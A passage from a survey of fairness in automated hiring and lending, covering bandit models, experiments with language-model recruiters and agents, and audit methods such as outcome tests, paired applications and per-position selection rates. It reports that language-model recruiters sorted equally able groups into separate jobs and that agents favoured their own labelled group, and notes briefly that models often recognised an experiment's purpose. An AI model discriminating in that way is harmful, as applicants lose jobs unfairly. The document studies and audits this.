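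For example, two hires leave a lot of uncertainty about θ. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 0.3 extends to about 1.2. An applicant from group b with a score of 6 has a predicted skill of 1.8, but it could plausibly be 7.3. The government would pay a firm the difference, 5.5, for hiring this person. Komiyama and Noda use a wider interval because past results influenced who was hired. As firms hire more people from the group, the interval narrows and the subsidy shrinks.

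This rule keeps regret to about √N, where N is the number of firms, even when one group is much smaller. But the total subsidy grows at about the same rate, and the payments never quite end. A "hybrid" version stops paying once the interval is narrow enough for ordinary variation among applicants to keep producing data. It has similar regret, and its total subsidy hardly grows with N.

The other remedy is the Rooney Rule, which the National Football League introduced for hiring coaches. In Komiyama and Noda's version, a firm must interview two finalists, one from each group, and the interviews provide extra information about skill. A finalist from group b sometimes does so well that the firm hires them despite the low prediction. Without the rule, both finalists usually come from group a and the underestimate persists.

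However, as long as the Rooney Rule is in force, it keeps some stronger applicants out of interviews. When group a has many more applicants, its second-best applicant is often better than the best from group b but is not interviewed. In the simulations, hiring under the rule lost more skill overall than hiring with no intervention. Ending the rule after the first 100 of 1,000 rounds reduced the loss and still made hiring fairer.

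Temporary measures work in Komiyama and Noda's model because group b's skills are fixed and firms only lack data about them. In Coate and Loury's model, workers choose whether to train, and a quota could preserve a negative stereotype. Komiyama and Noda expect that if workers in their model had the same choice, underestimating group b's skills would discourage the group from training and make the inequality worse.

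### Language models as recruiters

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar problem to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The model acts as a hiring consultant in an invented town whose residents come from four villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one person from each village applies for a job. The model picks one, learns whether the hire was a good fit, and earns a point if so. The jobs range from lawyer and doctor to childcare aide and janitor. Every applicant has a 90% chance of being a good fit for any job.

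The researchers ran this game 30 times for each combination of model and prompt. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen, and the prompts asked for either an immediate answer or reasoning first. The models tended to channel each village into its own kinds of jobs, more than human participants did in the same game. Newer and larger models did this more than older and smaller ones.

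The disparity that Komiyama and Noda describe starts with bad luck for one group, but here good luck is enough. The first Tufa whom the model hires as a lawyer will probably succeed, so choosing a Tufa for the next legal job looks safe, and the model may never gather evidence that people from the other villages are just as good. These choices don't lower its expected success rate, because everyone is equally likely to succeed.

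To check for associations from training, Wu and colleagues had five models fill single vacancies with no history, 20 times for each of 20 jobs. A stratification index, which is higher when each village has its own set of jobs, ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, well below the level for random assignment in the game. The models therefore started with no consistent association between villages and jobs.

Changing the conditions affected how much sorting took place:

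| Change | Effect on the stratification index |
|---|---|
| Success rate of 10% instead of 90% | Falls; GPT-4o gets close to random assignment |
| Success rates based on GPT-4o's own estimates for each job (6% to 87%) | GPT-4o at 0.82 when answering directly and 0.60 when reasoning first |
| Adding applicants' age, education, or both, in a version about resettling refugees | Falls by 0.43, 0.59 and 0.70 on average |
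| Adding hair colour, tattoo shape, or both, in the same version | Falls by 0.25, 0.44 and 0.42 on average |

When most hires fail, the model could get better results by hiring from another village. If it has information about individuals, it can base its choices on something other than their village.

Asking the models to be fair had a limited effect, but rewarding them for exploring worked much better. For each hire, Wu and colleagues added a bonus of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of people from the same village already hired for that type of job. The first such hire earns one extra point, and the second earns half a point. With this bonus, almost all the models except Gemini spread the jobs more evenly than random assignment would. But when the researchers made each village truly better at one type of job, the bonus led to fewer successful hires.

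The wording of the task may have encouraged sorting. The prompt includes the statement that "jobs may require different kinds of skills", and applicants in the original game differ only in their village, so a model that acts on this hint can sort them only by village.

Ordinary audits could easily miss the result. Suppose there are ten openings for each of four types of job, and each village gets all the jobs of one type. Each village then has 10 of the 40 jobs, a selection rate of 25%. Since people from every village are equally likely to be a good fit, demographic parity and equalized odds both hold on average. An auditor would have to look at each type of job separately to see that one village has a selection rate of 100% for it and the others have a rate of zero.

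Combining many runs could also hide the problem. If chance decides which village gets the legal jobs, each village will have about a quarter of them over 30 runs, but residents of a real town would experience only one run.

### Reputations among coworkers

In *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, Guo and Xu (2026) study language model agents that work, exchange messages and judge one another in a simulated workplace. The agents have numbers instead of names, and all agents in a run use the same model and prompts. Each receives random tasks, such as a data scientist's or a janitor's, and has an 80% chance of success at any of them. The agents see the results, talk to each other, and then assess which roles suit whom. In some runs, a "boss" agent later takes over assigning the tasks. The models were versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek.

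In one run that Guo and Xu show, the scores linking particular agents to particular jobs reached 0.8 to 1.0. Averaged over all runs, the scores were nearly uniform, so an agent's number did not predict its reputation. As a control for stereotypes learned in training, Guo and Xu repeated the runs with agents described by age, gender and appearance. The averages then ranged from 0.06 to 0.52, with the highest for a 28-year-old man with glasses as a data scientist. The difference between the two sets of averages supports the claim that the numbered agents' reputations came from events within each run.

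The boss appeared to strengthen these reputations. Guo and Xu's main index multiplies the largest job category's share by the logarithm of the number of categories. It averaged about 0.7 with random tasks and 0.9 with a boss. With four categories, the largest has about 50% of the total at 0.7 and 65% at 0.9, compared with 25% if all were equal. A measure of agreement among the agents rose from 0.3–0.5 to 0.6–0.8.

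It is hard to tell how much of this is noise. A handful of random tasks will also give an agent an uneven record, and Guo and Xu do not report what their index would be by chance or how many runs they did. They also used a language model to detect stereotypes in the logs, and it flagged them in 99% to 100% of cases for every model family. There was no comparison case where stereotypes should be absent, so the evaluator may flag them everywhere.

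These agents also aren't divided into groups. If everyone decides that agent 3 is the data scientist, the others may lose opportunities unfairly, but not because of a sensitive attribute. This unfairness would become group discrimination only if the agents extended their opinion of agent 3 to others like it.

### Favouritism as conformity

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tests whether agents extend their opinions in this way. The design comes from minimal-group experiments in psychology, which sort people into arbitrary groups to see whether they favour their own. Each society has eight agents in two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It then makes separate test decisions with or without the labels and the history. Chen ran about 4,400 societies, usually eight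 per condition, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

Favouritism is the number of points for the agent's own group minus the number for the other group. When agents could not keep any points, the label alone typically produced about 6 points of favouritism in the models that responded to it. When agents could keep points, this fell to about 2 and the history mattered more. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, the history added roughly 3.5 to 8 points, and agents also favoured strangers who had the same label as their group.

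Chen then replaced the real history with scripts. With labels hidden in the test and the option to keep points, favouritism was as follows:

| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most agents copied what they had seen their group do, even when that behaviour favoured the other group. Chen attributes this to conformity to observed behaviour rather than attachment to a group. An individual's record could also outweigh the group's. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, the 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest favoured their own group.

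Conformity can preserve favouritism but not start it. When the history was real, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so its agents saw even splits and kept making them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also began with even splits and developed almost no favouritism. In the other models, the first response to the label set the pattern that later rounds reinforced. The size of the history effect depends on the prompt's wording, and with a plain-prose prompt it disappeared in some of the smaller and mid-sized models.

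Chen's explanation does not directly apply to Wu and colleagues' recruiter, which belongs to none of the villages and has no other recruiters to copy. But both experiments show how much early observations can matter when agents use them to judge a whole group.

Chen also cites *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit that checked 576 simulations from 350 papers against six requirements: agents should have varied profiles, interact with each other, remember what happened, receive no instructions that dictate the result, and not recognize the experiment, and researchers should compare the results with real human data. The audit found that 91.1% of these studies broke at least one requirement, and that six recent models correctly identified the purpose of the experiment in 65.2% of cases. This evidence is narrower than Chen's claim that the audit found most reported collective effects among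 language models vanish or reverse under proper controls.

The claim about vanishing effects is based on repeats of only five experiments, none of which was about stereotypes or discrimination. Each experiment broke the rule about instructions or the rule about recognition. In one, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias when they heard fake news. Without that instruction, the share who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. Three other effects also weakened or disappeared. The fifth effect, the growth of networks in which a few agents have many friends, persisted under the new controls.

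The audit is still a reason for caution about the hiring game, because the game's prompt contains a hint. The requirement to compare agents with people matters less, because an applicant rejected by a language model has the same complaint whether or not a human recruiter would have acted that way.

### Polarization without discrimination

A population can also split into camps that don't correspond to its groups. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulate agents, usually 100 of them, that exchange opinions on yes-or-no questions. Each agent has a level of trust in every other agent, which increases when they agree. Agents move towards the opinions of those they trust and away from those of agents they distrust. Each agent also has a label, A or B, that carries no information about the questions.

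When agents ignore the labels, the population usually splits into two camps that distrust each other. Chance differences at the start determine who joins which camp. Each camp contains both As and Bs, so the split is polarization rather than discrimination.

The researchers then had some agents overestimate how much they agree with others who share their label and underestimate how much they agree with everyone else. If this bias is strong and common enough, agents come to trust their own group and distrust the other, but opinions may or may not divide along the same lines. On a scale from −1 to 1, the match between opinions and labels was 0.60 when every agent had a moderate bias, but only 0.03 when half the agents had a strong one. In the second case, agents distrusted the other group even though the groups' opinions did not differ systematically. Caticha and colleagues propose measuring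 such patterns across whole populations, because testing single agents can reveal a bias but not its effects.

They also checked the equations against a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its opinions moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements, and its trust did so in 86.0% of 712. These tests cover single reactions by one model. The populations were simulated agents that followed the equations.

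This mutual distrust does not necessarily leave either group worse off overall. Suppose the two groups are the same size and equally qualified, each has half of the employers, and every employer hires only from its own group. Selection rates and error rates are then equal across the whole market, so the market satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, although each employer violates both. If 80% of the employers belonged to group a, its members would get 80% of the jobs, and the market as a whole would also violate both criteria.

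### Which disparities need a difference at the start

| Case | Difference at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Komiyama and Noda, equal numbers of applicants | Chance | An underestimate that corrects itself |
| Komiyama and Noda, one group much smaller | Number of applicants | An underestimate that can last indefinitely |
| Wu and colleagues | Chance | Villages channelled into different jobs |
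| Guo and Xu | Chance | Reputations of individuals, not groups |
| Chen | The model's first response to a label | Favouritism, or none if the first splits are even |
| Caticha and colleagues, no bias | Chance | Two camps unrelated to labels |
| Caticha and colleagues, biased agents | Bias in favour of one's own label | Distrust between labels |

Wu and colleagues' experiment is the clearest evidence that a learning system can create a disparity between groups that start under the same conditions. The villages had equal numbers of applicants and equal success rates, and the models showed no consistent preference beforehand. But the game lasted only 40 rounds, so the experiment does not show that the disparity would be permanent. Komiyama and Noda's model produces a permanent disparity, but their proof requires one group to be much smaller.

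In both cases, the decision-makers also have to learn about each group separately. Komiyama and Noda assume that firms do this, and the recruiters in the original hiring game have little else to learn from. Caticha and colleagues' unbiased agents learn only about individuals and don't use labels in their calculations, so they could discriminate by label only by coincidence. The finding that such discrimination requires a bias therefore follows partly from the model's design. The model doesn't show what would happen if unbiased agents also estimated how far to trust each label, and early chance events affected those estimates. Chen's agents did apply what they had seen to strangers with the same label, which suggests that language models can generalize in this way.

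## Diagnostics that examine decisions and outcomes

To test for equalized odds, an auditor has to know which rejected applicants were qualified, but this is often unknown. The outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed as a way to detect double standards, needs results only for the people a decision-maker accepted. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be turning down Black applicants who are as creditworthy as the white applicants it accepts.

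### The outcome test and its averages

Becker's argument is about marginal cases, the people who only just get the loan or the job. If a firm applies one standard to everyone, its weakest hires from each group should be equally good. But records rarely show who was marginal, so researchers usually compare the average success of everyone the firm hired. That average also depends on how many strong applicants each group has, a problem called inframarginality.

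Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and the firm can estimate each applicant's chance of being qualified:

| Chance of being qualified | 90% | 70% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants from group a | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Applicants from group b | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The firm hires everyone in group a whose chance is at least 50%. For group b it may use the same standard or a higher one:

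| Group and standard | Hired | Share of hires who are qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Group a, at least 50% | 80 | 82.5% |
| Group b, at least 50% | 60 | 70% |
| Group b, at least 70% | 40 | 80% |
| Group b, at least 90% | 20 | 90% |

When the firm applies equal standards, group b's average is lower, so the outcome test wrongly indicates that the firm favours group b. When the firm requires 70% from group b, it discriminates against that group, but the group's average is still lower. The test gives the right answer only when the firm requires 90% from group b.

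*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) combines the outcome test with a comparison of selection rates. Under a single standard, a group with fewer strong applicants tends to have a lower selection rate and a lower success rate. Raising the standard for one group lowers its selection rate but raises its success rate. So if a group has a lower selection rate and a higher success rate, the decision-maker must be holding it to a higher standard. In the example, the combined test correctly detects discrimination when the firm requires 90% from group b, and is inconclusive in the other two cases. It is also inconclusive for the firm with 200 applicants that passed equalized odds, because group b had both a lower selection rate and a lower success rate there.

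The proof requires one group's share of applicants to rise or fall steadily as the chance of success increases. This condition can fail if a lender can tell good applicants from bad ones more easily in one group than in the other. In Gaebler and Goel's example, a lender applies the same standard to both groups but lends to 38% of one and 50% of the other. The first group also repays more often (67% against 62%), so the combined test wrongly indicates discrimination. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law students, bail and police searches. In simulations based on the same data, the test was almost always right when it indicated discrimination.

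They then applied the test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 agencies in California in 2022. Discrimination here means searching members of a group on weaker evidence, so its signs are a higher search rate together with a lower rate of finding contraband. The test indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which conflicts with most other research on policing. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), which applies the combined test to peer review, points out that an inconclusive result is not evidence of equal standards.

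Another way around inframarginality is the threshold test, which estimates each group's standard and its distribution of risk at the same time. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) introduced it with data on 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. Gaebler and Goel object that its results depend on the exact form of the statistical model. In *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, Yuan and Ye (2026) give an example from New York street stops around dusk. Comparing daylight with darkness assumes that each group's risk stays the same around dusk, but when they fitted the model separately to stops in daylight and in darkness, it produced very different distributions of risk for the same racial group. Their version assumes that each group has one distribution for both. In simulations it missed fewer biased precincts, but its estimates of the standards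 were less accurate.

### Comparing profits

A lender can charge risky borrowers more interest, so if it prices loans accurately, it should earn about the same return from every group even when default rates differ. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) applied this version of Becker's test to 79,251 loans that an online US platform made in 2019. The platform had estimated borrowers' race and gender from names and other data, because lenders may not record them.

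The platform earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. Black borrowers and men therefore got relatively cheap loans for their level of risk. The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and both groups were among the riskiest, so its caution does not explain the lower returns.

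The lender withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same features. This model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. Adding race and gender to it would correct these errors, but US lending law forbids lenders to use either attribute.

Comparing profits also makes the test useful for wages. In the market where false beliefs lower group b's pay, everyone is qualified, so both groups have a 100% success rate and the ordinary outcome test detects no difference. But the firm gains 0.9 from each hire in group b and only 0.5 from each hire in group a. In Kamp and Fish's market, firms can keep 91% of the surplus from group b and 31% from group a. An auditor who compared profits would find both gaps. But if everyone gets the same low offer, the firm's profit is the same for each group and the test detects no difference.

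A lender could not defend unequal loan prices by saying that one group has worse options elsewhere, as an employer might when it pays group b less. Coots and colleagues explain that US courts accept only creditworthiness as a reason for unequal loan prices, and have rejected appeals to "market forces", such as a shortage of other lenders where a borrower lives.

The outcome test also suits Komiyama and Noda's market, where two unlucky hires lead firms to underestimate group b. Firms rate an applicant from group b who scores 8 the same as one from group a who scores 2.4. If they hire applicants like these from both groups, those from group b will on average be far more skilled, which reveals that firms hold group b to a higher standard. But when group a has ten times as many applicants, firms almost never hire from group b, so there are almost no results to compare.

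The outcome test does worst on the training example, where low expectations of group b discourage its members from training. The firm hires nobody from group b, so there is no success rate to compare with group a's. If a court ordered the firm to hire everyone in group b who passed its test, only 19% of them would be qualified, compared with 86% of those from group a. The result of an outcome test would then be that the firm favours group b. This is correct in Becker's sense, because the firm would be accepting people with a lower chance of being qualified. But the outcome test takes those chances as given, so it cannot show that the firm's past refusals to hire from group b kept them low.

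### Paired applications

A more direct way to look for a double standard is to send an employer applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, usually the name. In a 2004 field experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that résumés with distinctively white names received substantially more callbacks than otherwise identical résumés with distinctively Black names. Because the researcher controls what differs, this method doesn't require labels or a statistical model of the applicants.

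*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of test to language models, which judge invented profiles in hiring, lending and medical triage. Each profile appears under six kinds of name, male and female for each of three groups (white, Black and Hispanic). The researchers collected 7,909 decisions from four models: Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, which come from one company, and the openly available Llama 3.1 8B.

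A language model may give the same profile a different score each time, so the researchers had to separate the effect of names from this noise. An earlier draft had compared the spread between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the difference between two runs on an identical profile. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which the draft treated as substantial disparity. But six random numbers are usually spread more widely than two. If noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average spread is

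2.53σ for six scores and 1.13σ for two scores

The ratio would be 2.25 even if names had no effect, so nearly the whole finding came from the method. Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model says yes at random 10% of the time, two answers differ in 18% of cases, but at least two of six answers differ in 47%, which is 2.6 times as often.

Morla and colleagues corrected this by comparing the spread over six names with the spread over six draws of noise. Across 40 combinations of model, field and prompt, the correction reduced the number above the noise level from 32 to 10. In most of those 10, the model repeated itself almost exactly, so there was hardly any noise to compare with.

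They also used a randomization test, which shuffles the scores among the six names within each profile and checks how often the shuffled group averages are at least as far apart as the actual ones. This can detect a small effect that recurs across profiles without widening the spread much. The test detected such an effect in 4 of 34 combinations, all in hiring. White male names had the lowest average in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. In one of the four, Sonnet advanced 50% of the profiles with white male names and 65% of those with Black female names.

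These results come from only 24 hiring profiles and five names per group, and a name can suggest social class as well as race. The researchers say they offer a method, not a general finding about language models. The choice of measure can also affect what an audit finds. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey et al., 2026) audited a résumé-ranking system with nine measures. Changes in candidates' scores were within tolerance for every group, but two ranking measures gave borderline results, one of them even for résumés with no sign of group membership. Testing only two versions of a person can also understate discrimination. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar et al., 2025) varied protected attributes in income data while keeping everything else about a person the same, and found cases where a neural network's outputs fell into about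 18 distinct levels.

A paired test would easily expose the firm that rejects all of group b, because if two people both pass its hiring test, only the one from group a gets the job. A paired test would also expose wage gaps that come from beliefs or threats, if the testers stay in the process long enough to receive an offer. A study that records only callbacks would miss these gaps. If everyone gets the same low offer, the paired test would find no difference between the testers.

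By design, the test does not measure differences in qualifications between groups. A firm that treats equally qualified people equally can pass even when a worse reputation makes training more expensive for group b and only 32% of that group is qualified, compared with 58% of group a.

Paired tests of language models can also miss bias that develops over a series of decisions. AgentFairBench makes each decision a separate request that leaves out the model's earlier decisions. The recruiters in Wu and colleagues' experiment showed no consistent preference when they filled a single vacancy, and began sorting applicants into jobs by village only as their own hires accumulated. To detect this, an auditor would have to insert the paired applicants partway through a run and keep the history.

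### A complainant and their neighbours

Field experiments require new applications, but a complaint usually concerns a past decision. Situation testing uses existing records to find comparable people. If a bank refused a woman a loan, an analyst finds the women and the men whose finances were most similar to hers and compares how often the bank refused each group.

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, object that women and men with the same salary may not be comparable if being a woman has lowered her salary. They use a causal model to estimate what the complainant's finances would have been if she were a man. In their example, a woman earning $35,000 would have earned $50,796. They then compare women like her with men like her counterfactual. If p_c is the share of the women whom the bank refused and p_t is the share of the men,

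difference = p_c − p_t

A difference above a chosen tolerance (zero in the experiments) is a possible case of discrimination, and a confidence interval shows whether chance could easily explain it.

They tested this on 5,000 artificial loan applications, 1,712 of them from women. The data-generating equations lowered women's salaries and account balances, and the bank's rule used only these two features. With 15 neighbours in each group, the methods found:

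| Method | Possible cases | Statistically significant cases |
|---|---|---|
| Situation testing | 55 | 44 |
| Counterfactual situation testing, neighbours only | 288 | 272 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 376 | 241 |
| Counterfactual situation testing, also counting the complainant and her counterfactual | 420 | 272 |

The last method found every case that counterfactual fairness found, and others. The bank would have made the same decision about one woman's counterfactual, so her case did not violate counterfactual fairness. But when she was included with her neighbours, the bank had refused half of the women in the comparison and none of the men. Alvarez and Ruggieri think such borderline cases matter because courts often want evidence of a pattern. They also prove that a decision can satisfy counterfactual fairness and still look discriminatory when compared with similar cases, and that the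 reverse is possible.

Finding more cases does not by itself show that a test is better. Here the researchers knew the true causal model because they had written it. If an analyst left out the effect of gender on finances, the woman's counterfactual would keep her actual salary and balance, and the method would find the same 55 cases as ordinary situation testing. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that the causal model represents an agreed view of the problem, which may not be the correct one.

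In the training example, ordinary situation testing would find discrimination against the people in group b who passed the test, because the firm rejected all their neighbours in group b and hired all those in group a. It would find no discrimination against people who failed. If the causal model includes an effect of group on training, counterfactual situation testing may also flag people who failed because they never trained, since their counterfactuals might have trained and passed. This is closer to what happened to them, but like counterfactual fairness, the method does not show how many people in group b would train if the firm hired differently.

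### One position at a time

Both kinds of comparison, like ordinary selection rates, depend on choosing the right people to compare. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies pymetrics, whose software screens job applicants for many employers. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database, then uses the model to decide whether to recommend each applicant. The data cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

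Bommasani and colleagues used the four-fifths rule from the EEOC's hiring guidelines. It flags a selection process if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group and the difference is statistically significant. With all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so pymetrics passes, as its own researchers had reported.

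The guidelines apply to each job separately, however, and then the result is different:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that fail the rule | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most successful one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The Asian shortfall is larger because Asian people submitted many more applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the study these figures are shares of applications.

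Failures in opposite directions cancel out in an average, as they did when Wu and colleagues' recruiter gave each village its own type of job. Even grouping the pymetrics data by occupation usually hid failures in individual positions. In business and financial jobs, Black applicants' overall rate was 83% of the highest rate, which passes, but about 14% of the individual positions failed.

An audit of each position would detect that recruiter and the firm that hires nobody from group b. It doesn't cover wages, and failing the audit does not show why the rates differ. Bommasani and colleagues had no information on how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they could not test for equalized odds or say whether any position broke the law. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, so the totals are probably too low.

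### The same people rejected everywhere

The study also tracked applicants across employers. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position rejected 42% of applicants, roughly the average, and the decisions were independent, about 3% of people with four applications would be rejected from all four. Employers rarely used exactly the same model. More often, their models differed but used the same stored record of how an applicant had played the games.

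Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. The researchers suggest that the extra rejections may be distinctive to relying on one vendor. The fictitious applicants were designed to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ, and some of those rejected by every pymetrics model may have been weak candidates that separate employers would also have turned down. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure this.

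In a simulation, 495 models assessed 939 applicants, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models. This is evidence against the idea that some people were unsuitable for any job. But people do not apply for every job. When the simulated applicants chose among jobs connected to those they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

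Repeated rejection can affect people of any group, so it isn't necessarily discrimination. An audit of one employer cannot detect it, because each employer sees only its own decisions. Repeated rejection can also affect wages in the bargaining models, where a candidate's wage depends on what other firms would offer. If one vendor's models reject a candidate nearly everywhere, that candidate has a poor outside option even at a firm that doesn't use those models.

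### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Even if an audit finds a disparity, the employer may be able to justify it as a business necessity. In a US disparate impact case, the claimant must then identify a less discriminatory alternative.

For software, this could mean training a rival model, which few claimants can afford. Developers also tend to protect their data and models as trade secrets. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes proving that a better model exists without building it. On a graph of prediction error against demographic parity gap, the best possible models form a curve called the Pareto frontier, along which nobody can reduce the gap without increasing the error. If the employer's model lies well away from the frontier, an alternative exists.

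Finding the frontier for a large model would normally require training many large models. Cen and colleagues derive a formula that gives an upper bound on the frontier based on model size and the amount of training data. The claimant trains as few as seven small models to fit the formula's unknown constants, then calculates the frontier for a model as large as the employer's. This requires test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the employer's model size and the amount of data used to train it. The employer would have to supply most of this, but not the model itself.

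The formula still worked in simulations that broke some of its assumptions. But Cen and colleagues tested it only on artificial data, and it covers only yes-or-no decisions, with demographic parity as the measure of fairness. Current practice is much simpler. Most practitioners interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) said that lenders mainly remove one input at a time and retrain the model. Companies' search methods and their chances of finding an alternative varied widely.

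For the recruiter that sorts villages into jobs, an alternative is easy to find. Everyone has the same chance of success, so the recruiter could spread the jobs evenly without reducing the expected number of successful hires. An alternative also exists in Komiyama and Noda's market, where pooling the data from both groups would improve the predictions and narrow the gap. In the example of the underpaid group, an employer could pay everyone 1.5 and get the same work done, so the dispute would be about whether saving 0.4 per hire counts as a business need.

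The search can fail in the training example because it evaluates every alternative on existing applicants. Hiring everyone who passes the test would lose money on group b at first and become profitable only when the next generation responded by training. No model fitted to data on current applicants would show that gain, because the people who would produce it have not yet decided to train.

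## Diagnostics that examine beliefs, incentives and the whole market

To see the benefit of hiring everyone in group b who passes the test, an auditor has to compare the current market with one in which firms and applicants have adjusted to that policy. The policy looks bad if the auditor assumes that the group will keep training as little as before. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) argues more broadly that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people, so judging its harms means examining the organizations and politics around it. Several proposals turn this idea into a definition or a measurement, but most have not yet been applied to real data.

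### Blatant unfairness

Fish and Stark's definition applies to an equilibrium, not to a classifier. In a game between two players who know the rules and each other's payoffs, an equilibrium is blatantly unfair to a player if

1. that player's payoff is zero or negative, and
2. another equilibrium exists in which both players' payoffs are positive.

The definition leaves open what fairness is, so an equilibrium that passes may still be unfair.

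In the wage model, the candidate breaks even at a wage of 1. Suppose the firm offers 0.9 because both sides believe the market pays no more. The candidate accepts and loses 0.1, while the firm gains 1.1. A wage of 1.5 would be an equilibrium under other beliefs and would give each side 0.5, so the offer of 0.9 is blatantly unfair, though an offer of 1.1 would not be.

Whether an offer counts as blatantly unfair therefore depends heavily on where zero is set. Fish and Stark treat zero as the line between payoffs a person can and can't accept, and assume that both sides agree on it. If the line were at a wage of 1.2, the offer of 1.1 would be blatantly unfair too. If the payoff were simply the salary, only unpaid work would be blatantly unfair.

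The second condition has little effect on the result in this model. Any wage from 0 to 3 is a self-confirming equilibrium under some beliefs, so a better equilibrium always exists, and an auditor needs to know only the wage and the break-even point. The test is therefore easy to apply, but a wage of 0.9 fails whether the beliefs behind it are true or false. Suppose the market pays 0.8, both for this candidate and for a replacement, and everyone knows it. The candidate accepts 0.8 and loses 0.2. This wage fails because there is a better equilibrium in which the firm wrongly thinks that everybody costs 1.5, pays 1.5, and never finds out. If the test allowed only Nash equilibria, the firm would have to know that it could fill the post for 0.8. It would never pay more, so no better equilibrium would exist and the wage of 0.8 would pass.

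Fish and Stark acknowledge that the choice of equilibrium concept matters morally, and they say that firms need not be deceived into paying more. In a case like this, the right response might be to change market conditions.

The second condition is different for games with more than two players. In the alternative equilibrium, the mistreated person must have a positive payoff, and everyone else must either do at least as well as before or have a positive payoff. Suppose a firm pays group a 1.5 and group b 0.9. Paying everyone 1.5 or 1.2 would satisfy this condition. At 1.2, people in group a would lose 0.3 but still have a payoff of 0.2. Taking a job from one person to give it to another who has no other options would not satisfy it, because the person who lost the job would have a negative payoff.

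The extended definition also gives a good result in the training example, where the search for a less discriminatory alternative failed. With the alternative job valued at zero and payoffs averaged, nobody in group b gains anything in the current equilibrium. If firms hired everyone who passed the test and the group adjusted, people who did not train would have a 20% chance of a job worth 0.8, for an average gain of 0.16, and people who trained would do at least as well. Firms would earn more and group a would lose nothing, so the current equilibrium is blatantly unfair to everyone in group b. However, the definition does not strictly cover this market, because it requires complete information and the firms cannot see who is qualified.

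An auditor can use the definition without knowing anyone's race or sex or deciding who deserves what, but it can miss a gap between groups. Fish and Stark claim that preventing blatant unfairness is necessary for preventing racial discrimination in hiring markets, and allow that it may not be sufficient. It isn't sufficient, because a firm that pays one group 1.5 and the other 1.1 passes. Kamp and Fish's market also passes if zero means getting none of the surplus, because people in group b keep 8.7% of it. So far, the definition has been used only in a thought experiment.

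### Envy-freeness

A rule is envy-free if nobody would rather have it judge them as a member of the other group. Patty and Penn, who take the idea from the theory of fair division, write this as

V(t, g) ≥ V(t, g′) for every type t and all groups g and g′

A person's type t covers traits that affect their choices, such as their cost of training. V is their expected payoff from the best choice available under the rule. People make the comparison after they know their type but before they receive a decision under the rule.

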